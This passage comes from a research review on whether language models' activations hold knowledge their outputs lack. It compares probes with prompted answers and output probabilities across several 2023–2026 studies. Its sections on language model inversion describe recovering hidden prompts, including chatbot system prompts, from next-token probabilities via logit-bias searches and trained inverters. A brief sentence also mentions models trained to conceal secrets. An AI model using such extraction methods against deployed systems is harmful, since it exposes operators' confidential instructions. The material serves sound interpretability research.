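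The definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the study tried only three. Each score used one prompt wording, and each fact had only one phrasing of its question. In early tests, Gekhman and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, which worked poorly. They did not train a classifier on the output probabilities, so no external score had the help from labels that the probe had. The study therefore shows that a trained probe beats three untrained scores, which is weaker evidence than the definition requires. Villuri and colleagues traced much of the gap in their own yes-or-no test to a shifted threshold, but a threshold cannot affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores.

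The prompts also told the models to reply with only the answer. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that letting a model reason first brings out correct answers that are otherwise practically unreachable, even on simple factual questions with no steps to work through. So an answer that never appears in 1,000 short replies may still appear after some reasoning.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues studied the same problem in 13 models, including frontier models, using only their outputs. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in the order of the original text and two in reverse,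 such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through activations. If so, a different prompt might be enough to get Gemma to answer the Volvo question with "Volvo Buses".

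### Missing, unreported or badly asked for

A probe may do better than a model's answers for at least three reasons. The model may lack the information, and the probe may have got it from its training labels or from some simpler clue. The model may have the information in its activations but be unable to use it in an answer. Or the researchers may have asked in a way that the model handles badly. Models trained to keep secrets may also conceal information deliberately, but the models in these studies had no such training.

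The models probably encode Gekhman's facts at least partly. The probe was not trained on the test answers, and most of the wrong candidates were names of the same type as the right ones, so clues about form could have given it only limited help. The results of Calderon and colleagues make it hard to tell whether the models were unable to report the facts or needed a better prompt.

Multiple-choice tests list the right answer among the options, so the model does not have to generate a name. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was more accurate than the model's own answers, and the second was often over 90 percent accurate. The activations therefore contained information about both the right answer and the answer the model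 would give, even when the two differed. This makes it less likely that the model's wrong answers are due to missing information, although the probe for the correct option was again trained on labels.

#### Analogies in sermons and stories

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gaps between probing a model's activations and asking the model directly. The test used 80 Latin sermons by Augustine, in which an expert had marked phrases that mirror each other in structure or meaning. Given one phrase, a system had to rank other phrases from the same sermon by how well they paralleled it. The measure was mean average precision, which is 1 if all the right phrases come first. A probe on the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93. The instruction-tuned version, asked to rate 20 candidates from 0 to 10, scored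 0.18.

The two scores were obtained with different information. Parallel phrases are usually close together, and a baseline that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, higher than the probe. The probe used activations from the whole sermon, which may well reveal which phrases are neighbours, so it could have succeeded without detecting any parallel in style or meaning. By contrast, McGovern and colleagues shuffled the candidates in the prompt to remove clues about position.

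The prompted score is also what guessing would give. If one of 20 candidates is right and the order is random, the expected score is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) / 20 ≈ 0.18

A Llama model eight times as large scored 0.17. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.90 and 0.91 on the same task, so the prompt contained enough information for a strong model to answer well. The small models may have failed because they could not rate 20 candidates in the required format or because they did not represent the parallels at all, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

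McGovern and colleagues also tested analogies between short stories, where a system had to find other stories that illustrated the same proverb. The probe and the prompted 1-billion-parameter model both scored about 0.35. But the prompted model ranked a matching story above a non-matching one only 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The two methods seem to have scored the same because neither found much. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.82, so the task was possible, and the most natural explanation is that the small model had not identified what the stories had in common.

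#### Which tools a request needs

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) controlled better for simple clues in *Structured but Silent*. They classified requests to an AI assistant by three properties: whether the request needs outside information, needs processing beyond a lookup, and changes anything in the outside world. Linear probes on four open models, trained on 1,600 labelled requests, got all three properties right for 92.5 to 94.8 percent of 920 test requests. The same models did substantially worse when asked to classify the requests after seeing four examples.

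Choo and colleagues also wrote requests with misleading words. One gives the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and then asks for that number. The title suggests a check of live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. On such requests, the probes, which read the models' activations, beat the best text-only classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points. The activations therefore seem to contain information about what a request requires, beyond its wording.

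The gap between probe and answer is harder to interpret, because the classes follow the researchers' own rules. For instance, a request to find a hotel counts as changing nothing even if the user plainly intends to book a room. The probe could learn such rules from 1,600 cases, but the four examples in the prompt cannot cover all eight combinations of the three properties. A model could represent what a request requires and still give the wrong label because the prompt did not make the rules clear enough.

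#### Emphasis in spoken sentences

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, tested both simple clues and bad questions more thoroughly. They used English audiobooks in which software had labelled every word as not emphasised, emphasised or strongly emphasised, based on the recording. Language models had to predict these labels from the text alone. The results for the open model Qwen3.8 27B were:

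| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always giving a word its most common label | 62.0% |
| Probe on the token embeddings, before any context | 62.9% |
| Probe on the best layer | 66.7% |
| Asking the model, with no examples | 58.6% |
| Asking the model, with 500 examples | 62.0% |

The probe on the token embeddings is the important control because it had the same labelled training data as the other probe but no access to the surrounding sentence. Labels and word identity alone therefore explain 62.9 percent, and the remaining 3.8 points must come from the model's processing of the context.

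The probe's training set contained about 116,000 utterances, far more than the 500 in the longest prompt. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis argue that this is not an unfair advantage, because the probe is a measuring instrument and training it teaches the language model nothing. Their argument is good if the question is what the activations contain, but it is less convincing as evidence that the model cannot report the information, because the model had to infer what the labels meant from at most 500 examples.

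They tested several ways the prompt might have been at fault. Adjusting the model's label probabilities to correct for any misplaced cut-offs between levels raised accuracy only from 62.0 to 62.3 percent. Asking the model which words a reader would say longest and loudest did not help, nor did asking it to compare words in pairs.

A further test looked only at words that readers emphasised in some sentences and not in others, so a system given the word without its context could only guess. The probe on the best layer had an AUC of 0.69, and the probe on the token embeddings had 0.52. The model's own answers scored 0.53 without examples and 0.63 with 500. With 500 examples, the answers were about 63 percent of the way from the embedding probe's score to the best-layer probe's, so much of the model's apparent inability to report context was a problem with the prompt that examples could fix.

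Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the rest of the gap probably arises because the labels record how one person read the sentence, while the model describes a plausible reading. Two people reading the same text agreed on only 63.8 percent of labels. Other prompted models seemed to follow a rule of thumb. GPT-4o marked the last word of an utterance as strongly emphasised 81 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent in the recordings.

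The model also leaves out little information compared with what is missing from the text. With 500 examples, the model's answers were 4.7 points less accurate than the probe. A classifier that used the recordings reached 84.7 percent accuracy, 18 points above the probe, largely because the recordings captured how each reader chose to say the sentence.

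## The case that output probabilities still hold most of the missing information

When a probe beats a model's answers, the extra information may still be present in the model's output probabilities. The studies of hidden knowledge compared their probes only with the model's text or with a few scores computed from its probabilities. But a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and together these probabilities contain almost everything in the final vector.

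### Solving for the final vector

Let h be the final vector and wᵢ the column of the unembedding matrix for token i. The token's logit is wᵢ · h, which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. Softmax then gives

log pᵢ = wᵢ · h − log Z

where Z is the sum of all the exponentiated logits. Z is the same for every token, so it cancels when an observer subtracts one log-probability from another:

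log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Each difference is a linear equation in the coordinates of h. An observer needs 4,096 independent equations to solve for all 4,096 coordinates, and therefore needs 4,097 of the roughly 128,000 probabilities.

Suppose the final vector is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three tokens, with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The natural logarithm of 0.665/0.090 is 2 and that of 0.245/0.090 is 1, so anyone who has the probabilities can recover both numbers in the vector. Someone who sees just the most likely token learns only that the first number is positive and larger than the second.

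An observer needs the unembedding matrix to find h itself. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves that the differences equal h multiplied by some fixed matrix, even when the observer doesn't know the unembedding matrix. If the fixed matrix has an inverse, the differences hold the same information as h. In practice, some tokens have nearly redundant columns, so Nazir and colleagues chose tokens at random and added 100 extra.

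A linear probe on h computes a weighted sum of h's coordinates. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of log-probability differences, so some weighted sum of log-probabilities gives exactly the same score as the probe.

Solving for activations from the output probabilities recovers only the vector that enters the unembedding matrix. Most models normalise the top layer's output just before that step, which discards its length. If the probabilities are rounded, the recovered vector is also only approximate. More importantly, if a middle layer holds information that the upper layers drop, neither the final vector nor the probabilities will contain it.

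Companies that sell access to a model usually show only a few probabilities, or none. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) described a way to get the rest. The method works if the software always picks the most likely token and lets users add a bias, a number of their choice, to any token's logit. Suppose the model outputs "58" and an observer wants to know the probability of "Great". The observer keeps doubling the bias on "Great" until the model outputs "Great", then narrows down the smallest bias that does this. If that bias is 6.3, the logit of "Great" is 6.3 below that of "58", which makes "Great" about 545 times less likely.

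Repeating this search for every token gives the full distribution. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that would take about 100,000 searches, but Nazir and colleagues estimate that the linear equations reduce the number to about 4,600. By 2025, some companies had withdrawn the bias option.

### Rebuilding hidden prompts from probabilities

Morris and colleagues were the first to rebuild prompts from a model's next-token probabilities. They began with 100 texts from Wikipedia, replaced one word in each with a synonym, and compared the probabilities before and after. When the replaced word was far from the end of the text, the probabilities of the most likely tokens hardly changed. But many of the stored digits still changed, mostly in the probabilities of tokens the model would almost never choose.

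They then trained a second language model, with 222 million parameters, to reconstruct the prompt from one set of 32,000 probabilities. After training on about 2.3 million prompts, it exactly recovered 27 percent of new prompts given to the base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and 23 percent of those given to the chat version. Many of the failures were close. For example, it reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as a question with the same structure about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

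Morris and colleagues also trained a similar model on the chat version's text instead of its probabilities, and it recovered no prompts exactly. Reconstruction also suffered when the inverter received only the top few probabilities, and it stayed poor until the inverter received almost the whole distribution.

Nazir and colleagues improved on this by recording the probabilities at each step of the reply. They used the linear equations to compress each set of probabilities to about the size of the final vector, then trained an inverter on the resulting sequence. The table gives the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that the inverter recovered exactly. Its training data included no prompts from the code or safety collections.

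| Reply tokens used | Prompts like those in training | Code prompts | Prompts from a safety dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| 32 | 47.0% | 59.6% | 11.9% |
| 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

Part of the gain from longer replies comes from the text itself, because models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts. In one example, the inverter first recovered "afraid" when the reply reached "fear". However, it first recovered "felt" when the reply reached "have", a much weaker clue. An earlier method that used only the text of replies recovered 21.1 percent of the ordinary prompts and 16.9 percent of the code prompts.

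The inverter did poorly on system prompts, the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots, with an F1 of 38 on one collection and 34 on another. It also did poorly on models it had not been trained on. When Nazir and colleagues applied it to Mistral 7B, its F1 on ordinary prompts was 38, compared with 61 for the method that used text.

These figures are lower bounds on what the probabilities contain. One complete set of probabilities determines the final vector, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this vector almost certainly differs for every prompt. The 24.3 percent figure for a single token therefore measures how well the inverter decodes the vector, and a better inverter might recover more.

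The same is true of text. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a language model to write backwards, predicting each token from the ones that follow it. To make the training data, they had the target model generate text starting from every token in its vocabulary, then reversed the texts. They then trained the backward model further on 400 real prompts and their replies.

Given a single reply and no probabilities, the method exactly recovered about 65 percent of 100 test prompts to the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It recovered 17 percent for Llama 2 7B Chat, which splits text into different tokens from the backward model. Emitted text can therefore hold far more information about the prompt than the zero percent recovery in 2023 suggested, at least when the reply is long. The results do not show whether this method is better than that of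 Nazir and colleagues, because the prompts were short and came from a different collection.

### What a one-word answer about a picture leaves behind

A reply may reveal its prompt simply by repeating it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether the logits behind a one-word answer also hold information that the question did not ask for. They showed vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured shapes and asked questions of the form "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word". They then tested how well linear probes could predict properties of the scene from the hidden states and from sets of logits for the first token of the reply.

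These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| What the probe reads | Colour of the object in the question (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| More than 500 logits | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| About 70 logits | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| About 35 logits | 0.84 | 1.51 |
| Top two logits, for "Yes" and "No" | 0.14 | 1.78 |
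| Baseline without the model | 0.12 | 2.00 |

The two logits that decide the answer hold almost no information about colour, but about 35 logits hold nearly as much as the best hidden state, closing 99 percent of the gap between the baseline and that state. For the number of other objects, 35 logits close only 35 percent of the gap, and more than 500 logits close 83 percent.

Colour is a favourable case because the question often names it. If the question mentions "the blue sphere", a probe could get the colour from the word "blue" rather than from the picture. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore compared properties that the question mentioned with those it did not. Probes could predict both from the logits, but were more accurate on the mentioned ones. Probes on the logits do less well on the object's material, metal or rubber, than on its colour. They score 0.62 with 35 logits and 0.82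 with more than 500, compared with 0.84 for the best hidden state and 0.50 for guessing.

The upper layers seem to drop little of this information, since hidden states from the last layer usually did about as well as those from the best layer. Most of the loss came from showing fewer logits.

#### Only the top 20

The 35 logits in the table belong to the same tokens for every question, rather than being the 35 highest for each one. Fedzechkina and colleagues chose the tokens whose logits rose highest anywhere in the training data. The probe could therefore use a token's exact logit even when it ranked far down the list for a particular picture. Users of a commercial service usually can't do this, because many services show only the 20 most likely tokens for each reply.

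To simulate such a service, the researchers hid every logit outside the top 20 for each question and replaced it with the smallest visible value. Accuracy on colour fell from 0.84 to 0.37 with the set of 35 tokens, and from 0.85 to 0.48 with the set of more than 500. The average error in the number of other objects rose from 0.84 to 1.55 with the larger set, not far from the baseline of 2.00.

Photographs gave similar results. Probes predicted whether a picture contained a person when the question was about something else, such as a bicycle. A probe on the best hidden state scored 0.94, one on about 450 logits scored 0.92, and one on the same logits with only the top 20 visible scored 0.58. Guessing gives 0.50.

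A user who sees 20 probabilities can learn something about the unmentioned parts of a picture, but far less than one who sees several hundred. The user also needs labelled examples to train a probe. In tests on two properties, probes did better than chance with as few as 100 examples and improved little beyond about 5,000.

### A model that answers YES to everything

Unlike the contents of a picture, the validity of an argument is something the model has to work out. Villuri and colleagues tested how much of the model's verdict reaches the logits. In each of 1,200 questions, they gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not". Some edits only swapped two phrases, so the valid and invalid versions used the same words.

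The model answered YES 1,200 times and was right exactly half the time. A linear probe on its activations had an AUC of 0.964 on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data. The margin between the model's YES and NO outputs, which required no training, had an AUC of 0.887. Counting the words that the conclusion shared with the premises gave an AUC of 0.759.

Valid conclusions generally had larger margins than invalid ones, but every margin was positive. The average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point at which the answer changes from YES to NO. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.4 and 3.1, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.8 and 2.5. The model answers YES to all four with the cut-off at zero, but would get all four right if the cut-off were moved to 2.93.

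Villuri and colleagues fitted cut-offs averaging 2.93 and again tested them only on logical structures left out of the fitting. Fitting this single number raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. They got the same accuracy without any labels by placing the cut-off at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by about the same amount, to 81.4 percent. The examples mostly corrected the model's bias towards YES, lowering the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. They hardly improved its ranking of the conclusions, with the AUC of the margin going from 0.880 to 0.893, which suggests that they taught the model little logic.

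The bias also varied with the wording of the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of wording, answer labels and option order across five models. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93, but the quality of the ranking varied much less. Rephrasing a question can therefore make a model seem to gain or lose knowledge when only its cut-off has moved.

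Letting the small model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2 percent, higher than any cut-off could achieve. Villuri and colleagues think the extra tokens let the model do more computation, so the improvement probably doesn't come only from reading out a verdict that already existed.

#### Larger models

| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
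| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The bias towards YES disappears in the larger models, and the probe's advantage over the margin shrinks from 0.076 to about 0.01. The 8-billion-parameter model does worse than the smaller one when it answers freely, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contain neither YES nor NO. Its logits still separate valid from invalid conclusions almost as well as the probe does.

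A small gap remains. The model with 4 billion parameters got 82 questions wrong, and a probe trained on other logical structures was right on 63 percent of them.

The bias towards YES does not come from training models to please users. The base version of the smallest model, which had no such training, already answered YES almost every time.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, Villuri and colleagues use the AUC of a probe and the AUC of the margin to distinguish three cases:

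| Case | Probe | Margin | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new cut-off, or examples in the prompt |
| Concealed | High | Near 0.5 | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing that only reads the model's verdict |

The logic questions were mainly a case of miscalibration. To check that their method could also find nothing, the researchers wrote a task about an ant that walks around a grid. Each question lists the ant's moves, such as three units left and two up, and proposes a final position, which the model must classify as correct or incorrect. The incorrect positions were the correct answers to other questions, so the position alone didn't indicate whether it was correct.

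The smallest model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no information about the correct answer to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The model seems to have partly worked out the shorter paths, but the margin's gain over chance (0.5) was less than half the probe's. On the logic questions, it was 83 percent of the probe's. If "output" means the margin, then the output holds most of the missing information on the logic questions but not on the path task.

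The margin, however, is a single number, and the other logits may contain a verdict that it lacks. If the verdict is anywhere in the final vector, the linear equations guarantee that the logits contain it too, so an observer with enough probabilities would not need the activations. Only a verdict that the upper layers have dropped is hidden from someone who sees every probability. Villuri and colleagues did not train a probe on the full set of logits, so their results cannot show whether a verdict missing from the margin was still in the other logits or whether the upper layers had dropped it.

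A shifted cut-off also fails to explain the errors when the model attaches the answer labels the wrong way round. Some prompts asked for "B" if the conclusion was valid and "A" if it was not. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked the invalid conclusion above the valid one in about 97% of pairs. Moving the cut-off cannot fix a reversed ranking. But an observer who noticed the problem could reverse the ranking and get an AUC of 0.97, so the logits had kept the information even though the model could not use the labels correctly.

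The verdict may also be less impressive than a probe's score suggests. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, because some invalid conclusions sounded implausible on their own. The premises mattered much more when the edit swapped the roles of two things in a sentence. In those cases, removing the premises lowered the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592.

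### When the visible answer is enough

Most earlier studies of hidden knowledge let models write their own answers, then trained a probe to predict whether each answer was correct. Villuri and colleagues repeated this design by having models write the conclusions, and compared the probes with a simple classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, including its length, format and completeness.

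With correctness judged by a keyword test, the ten features had an AUC of 0.870 and the probes 0.856. Two strong language models then graded the answers more carefully. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the ten features had an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for the probes. Adding the activations to the ten features did not improve the predictions.

The explanation is that these models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone could see were wrong. A probe that detects a fragment doesn't reveal information missing from the output.

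The keyword labels added to the problem because they depended partly on an answer's length and form, so a probe could predict them by detecting those features. Careful grading reduced the share of answers marked correct from 15.7 to 5.5 percent and changed which methods worked best.

Probes had a similar problem when used to predict success before the model had written anything. On new logical structures, four measures of difficulty that an observer could compute from the question, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success better than every probe.

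A study in which models write freely has to rule out clues in the visible text, such as length and format, before it can credit the activations with extra information about correctness. The evidence here doesn't rule out such information. Length and format will also reveal much less if a model writes fluent, complete answers whether it is right or wrong.

### How far this explains the gap on factual questions

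A shifted cut-off cannot explain the 40 percent gap that Gekhman and colleagues reported, because K depends only on the order of the answers. The ten features of visible text probably don't explain it either, because most of the candidate answers were short names of the same type.

The linear equations are a more serious challenge, because the definition of hidden knowledge requires a probe to beat every possible score based on token probabilities. A linear probe on the final vector is equivalent to one of these scores, so it cannot demonstrate hidden knowledge. The evidence has to come from information in an earlier layer that is missing from the final vector.

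Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe for every layer and kept the one that did best on a small set of development questions. If the best layer was near the top, a classifier trained on the full set of probabilities might close most of the gap. If it was in the middle, the upper layers may have dropped some of the information. Training the classifier on the same questions and labels as the probe would show how much of the 40 percent gap is due to information missing from the probabilities, rather than to the three scores they tried failing to capture it.

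An ordinary user would still not have access to the knowledge, because the classifier would need thousands of probabilities for each answer and a set of labelled examples, and the user sees only a name such as "BMW". P(True), the best of the three scores, is much easier to obtain but did not close the gap.

There is also some evidence that factual questions differ from reasoning tasks. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's, using questions on which the models disagreed. Both kinds of probe were trained to predict whether the first model's answer was right. On factual questions, the probes on the model's own activations predicted better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but in mathematics they had no such advantage. So on factual questions, a model's activations hold information about its own success that another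 model's do not supply. The comparison did not include the first model's output probabilities, which may hold the same information.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) did compare activations with output probabilities on factual questions. They gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 about 7,200 trivia questions, then showed it its own answers and asked whether they were correct. The model had the same kind of bias as the small model in the logic test, approving 98 percent of its correct answers but also 68 percent of its wrong ones.

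The researchers then gave the model a second attempt and tried to predict, among the wrong answers it changed, which new answers would be right. They combined three measures from the outputs: the log-probability of the first answer, the model's stated confidence, and the difference between the log-probabilities of the two verdicts, which corresponds to the margin of Villuri and colleagues. Together, these had an AUC of 0.475, no better than guessing. A probe on the activation at the line break just after the first answer had an AUC of 0.614.

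An AUC of 0.614 is a weak signal, and the comparison again used three numbers instead of the full set of probabilities. But choosing a different cut-off could not have closed this gap. The probe also read layer 30, well below the top of the network, so the linear equations do not guarantee that the same information reached the output.

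## The case that the reading tool supplies the information

A correct reading of an activation does not always show that the activation contained the answer. If hidden states keep the whole prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for idealised models, a strong enough reading tool could recover "27 + 31" from the activations for the homework message. It could then add the numbers itself and report 58, even if the activations held only the question.

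Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations keep all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn to do any task itself.

The information a reading tool can add depends on the type of tool. A linear probe with 4,096 weights contains no facts about the world, but it can learn from its training labels which words or names usually go with a right answer. A verbalizer, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, has billions of weights and can answer many questions without any activations.

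### Testing a probe on random labels

Hewitt and Liang tested how easily a probe can learn a task on its own. They used ELMo, an earlier language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

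Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes each label 9 of 10 words correctly on the real task. On the control task, the first gets 4 right and the second gets 9, so their selectivities are 50 and 0 percentage points. The second probe memorises so well that it might have got its score on the real task by learning each word's usual part of speech.

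Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast between a linear probe and a small neural network:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's extra 0.1 points on the real labels may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also changed which one looked better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent) than on its second (96.6 percent), but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0).

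Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control task always gives it the same random label, so the ideal probe for that task only has to memorise each word's label. A probe could be bad at that and still infer grammar from the surrounding words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Its probing method scored 74.48 percent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real labels, although other tests in the paper had found the method highly selective. The random label depends on the word, and the activations identify the word, so the activations also contribute to the score on random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits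 needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of training to reach high accuracy gets a worse score.

Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes adapted to a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a written chain of reasoning will help the model succeed when it answers directly. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other pattern. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, with AUCs higher by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

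### A reader that sees only the text

Testing whether the real labels were obvious from the prompt requires a comparison with a reader that has the text but no activations, rather than a comparison with random labels. Garg used such a reader to test the age probes.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares probes that detect harmful requests with text-only classifiers. Both the harmful and the harmless training prompts use alarming words, as in "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?". Tsatsos tested each classifier on types of prompt absent from its training data. The best text-only classifier, which counted short runs of characters, had an AUC of 0.728. Probes on four models had AUCs from 0.878 to 0.931, so they detected something that these counts missed.

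The probes' advantage was smaller on prompts from another source, where they scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text-only classifier scored 0.640. At their default cut-off, the probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions, so they were partly detecting an alarming tone. Tsatsos also cites *False Sense of Security* (Cheng Wang, Zeming Wei and others, 2026), which found that simple word counts matched its probes for malicious requests.

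A probe's advantage over a text-only reader also depends on how strong that reader is. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared probes with a classifier built on an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector for search and comparison. The embedding classifier was 92.5 percent accurate at deciding whether sentences concerned social issues, and the best probe was 92.2 percent accurate. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes that identified kinds of reasoning step did better overall than word-based classifiers for all three models. The main exception was breaking a problem into parts, a step the models introduced with stock phrases.

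If a reader given only the text does as well as one given the activations, the model may still have drawn the conclusion itself. For example, a text-only reader can get 58 from "27 + 31" whether or not the model added the numbers.

Another language model makes an especially strong text-only reader. *Masked by Consensus* used probes on one model's activations to predict whether another model would answer a question correctly. On the full sets of factual questions, these probes did about as well as probes on the answering model's own activations for two of the three models. On mathematical questions, they did about as well for all three. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones, so a probe that detected hard questions could predict either model's success.

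Even on the factual questions where the models differed, using a model's own activations closed only about 5 percent of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. This advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones, as one would expect if the extra information came from the model's own recall of facts.

### Predicting a model's recipes

A probe can also get much of its score from how common each label is. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. Two training methods raised the share of recipes that left out all five ingredients from 4 to about 90 percent. But when asked to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and they themselves would avoid, the trained models named an average of 0.16 or 0.07 of the five, compared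 with 0.48 for the untrained model.

This looks like a rule that the model follows but cannot state, so one might expect a probe to find it in the activations. Agarwal trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which of the five ingredients the model's recipe would leave out. The test covered 100 new dishes, or 500 predictions:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Predicting "left out" every time | 65.0% |
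| Predicting the more common outcome for each ingredient | 77.4% |
| Best linear probe | 81.6% |
| Best probe of any kind | 83.8% |
| The model's own report | 87.8% |

Most of the best probe's gain of almost 19 points over the 65 percent baseline can be matched without seeing any activations, because the recipes left out some ingredients far more often than others. They left out heavy cream 94 percent of the time and garlic only 19 percent, so always predicting "left out" for cream and "used" for garlic is usually right. Applied to all five ingredients, this method is correct 81, 73, 94, 72 and 67 percent of the time, an average of 77.4 percent. The best probe beats that average by 6.4 points, almost all of it from soy sauce and sugar. Probes at layer 8 scored exactly 77.4 percent, so they had learned nothing about individual dishes.

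The remaining 6.4 points may be unrelated to the trained rule. A Scandinavian salmon dish contains no soy sauce whether or not anyone has banned it, so a probe could predict the missing ingredient by detecting the cuisine. This explanation is more plausible because garlic was missing from only 19 percent of the recipes used to test the probes. A model that leaves out all five ingredients for about 90 percent of dishes must leave out garlic at least that often, so the labels may reflect ordinary cooking more than the ban.

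Agarwal got the model's own report by asking which ingredients it would personally use. The answers correctly predicted its recipes 87.8 percent of the time, getting 20 more of the 500 predictions right than the best probe did. The report has the same problem with labels, but it covers the same dishes, so the comparison is fair. Although this was a single run on one model, it is enough to undermine the idea that the activations held knowledge the model could not express, because the model did well when asked what it would use, even though it did poorly when asked to list what it avoided.

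### Verbalizers that answer from their own knowledge

A verbalizer can answer correctly because its own weights already encode the fact. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers convey privileged information, meaning information available from the internal states of the model under study (the "target") but not from observing its inputs and outputs.

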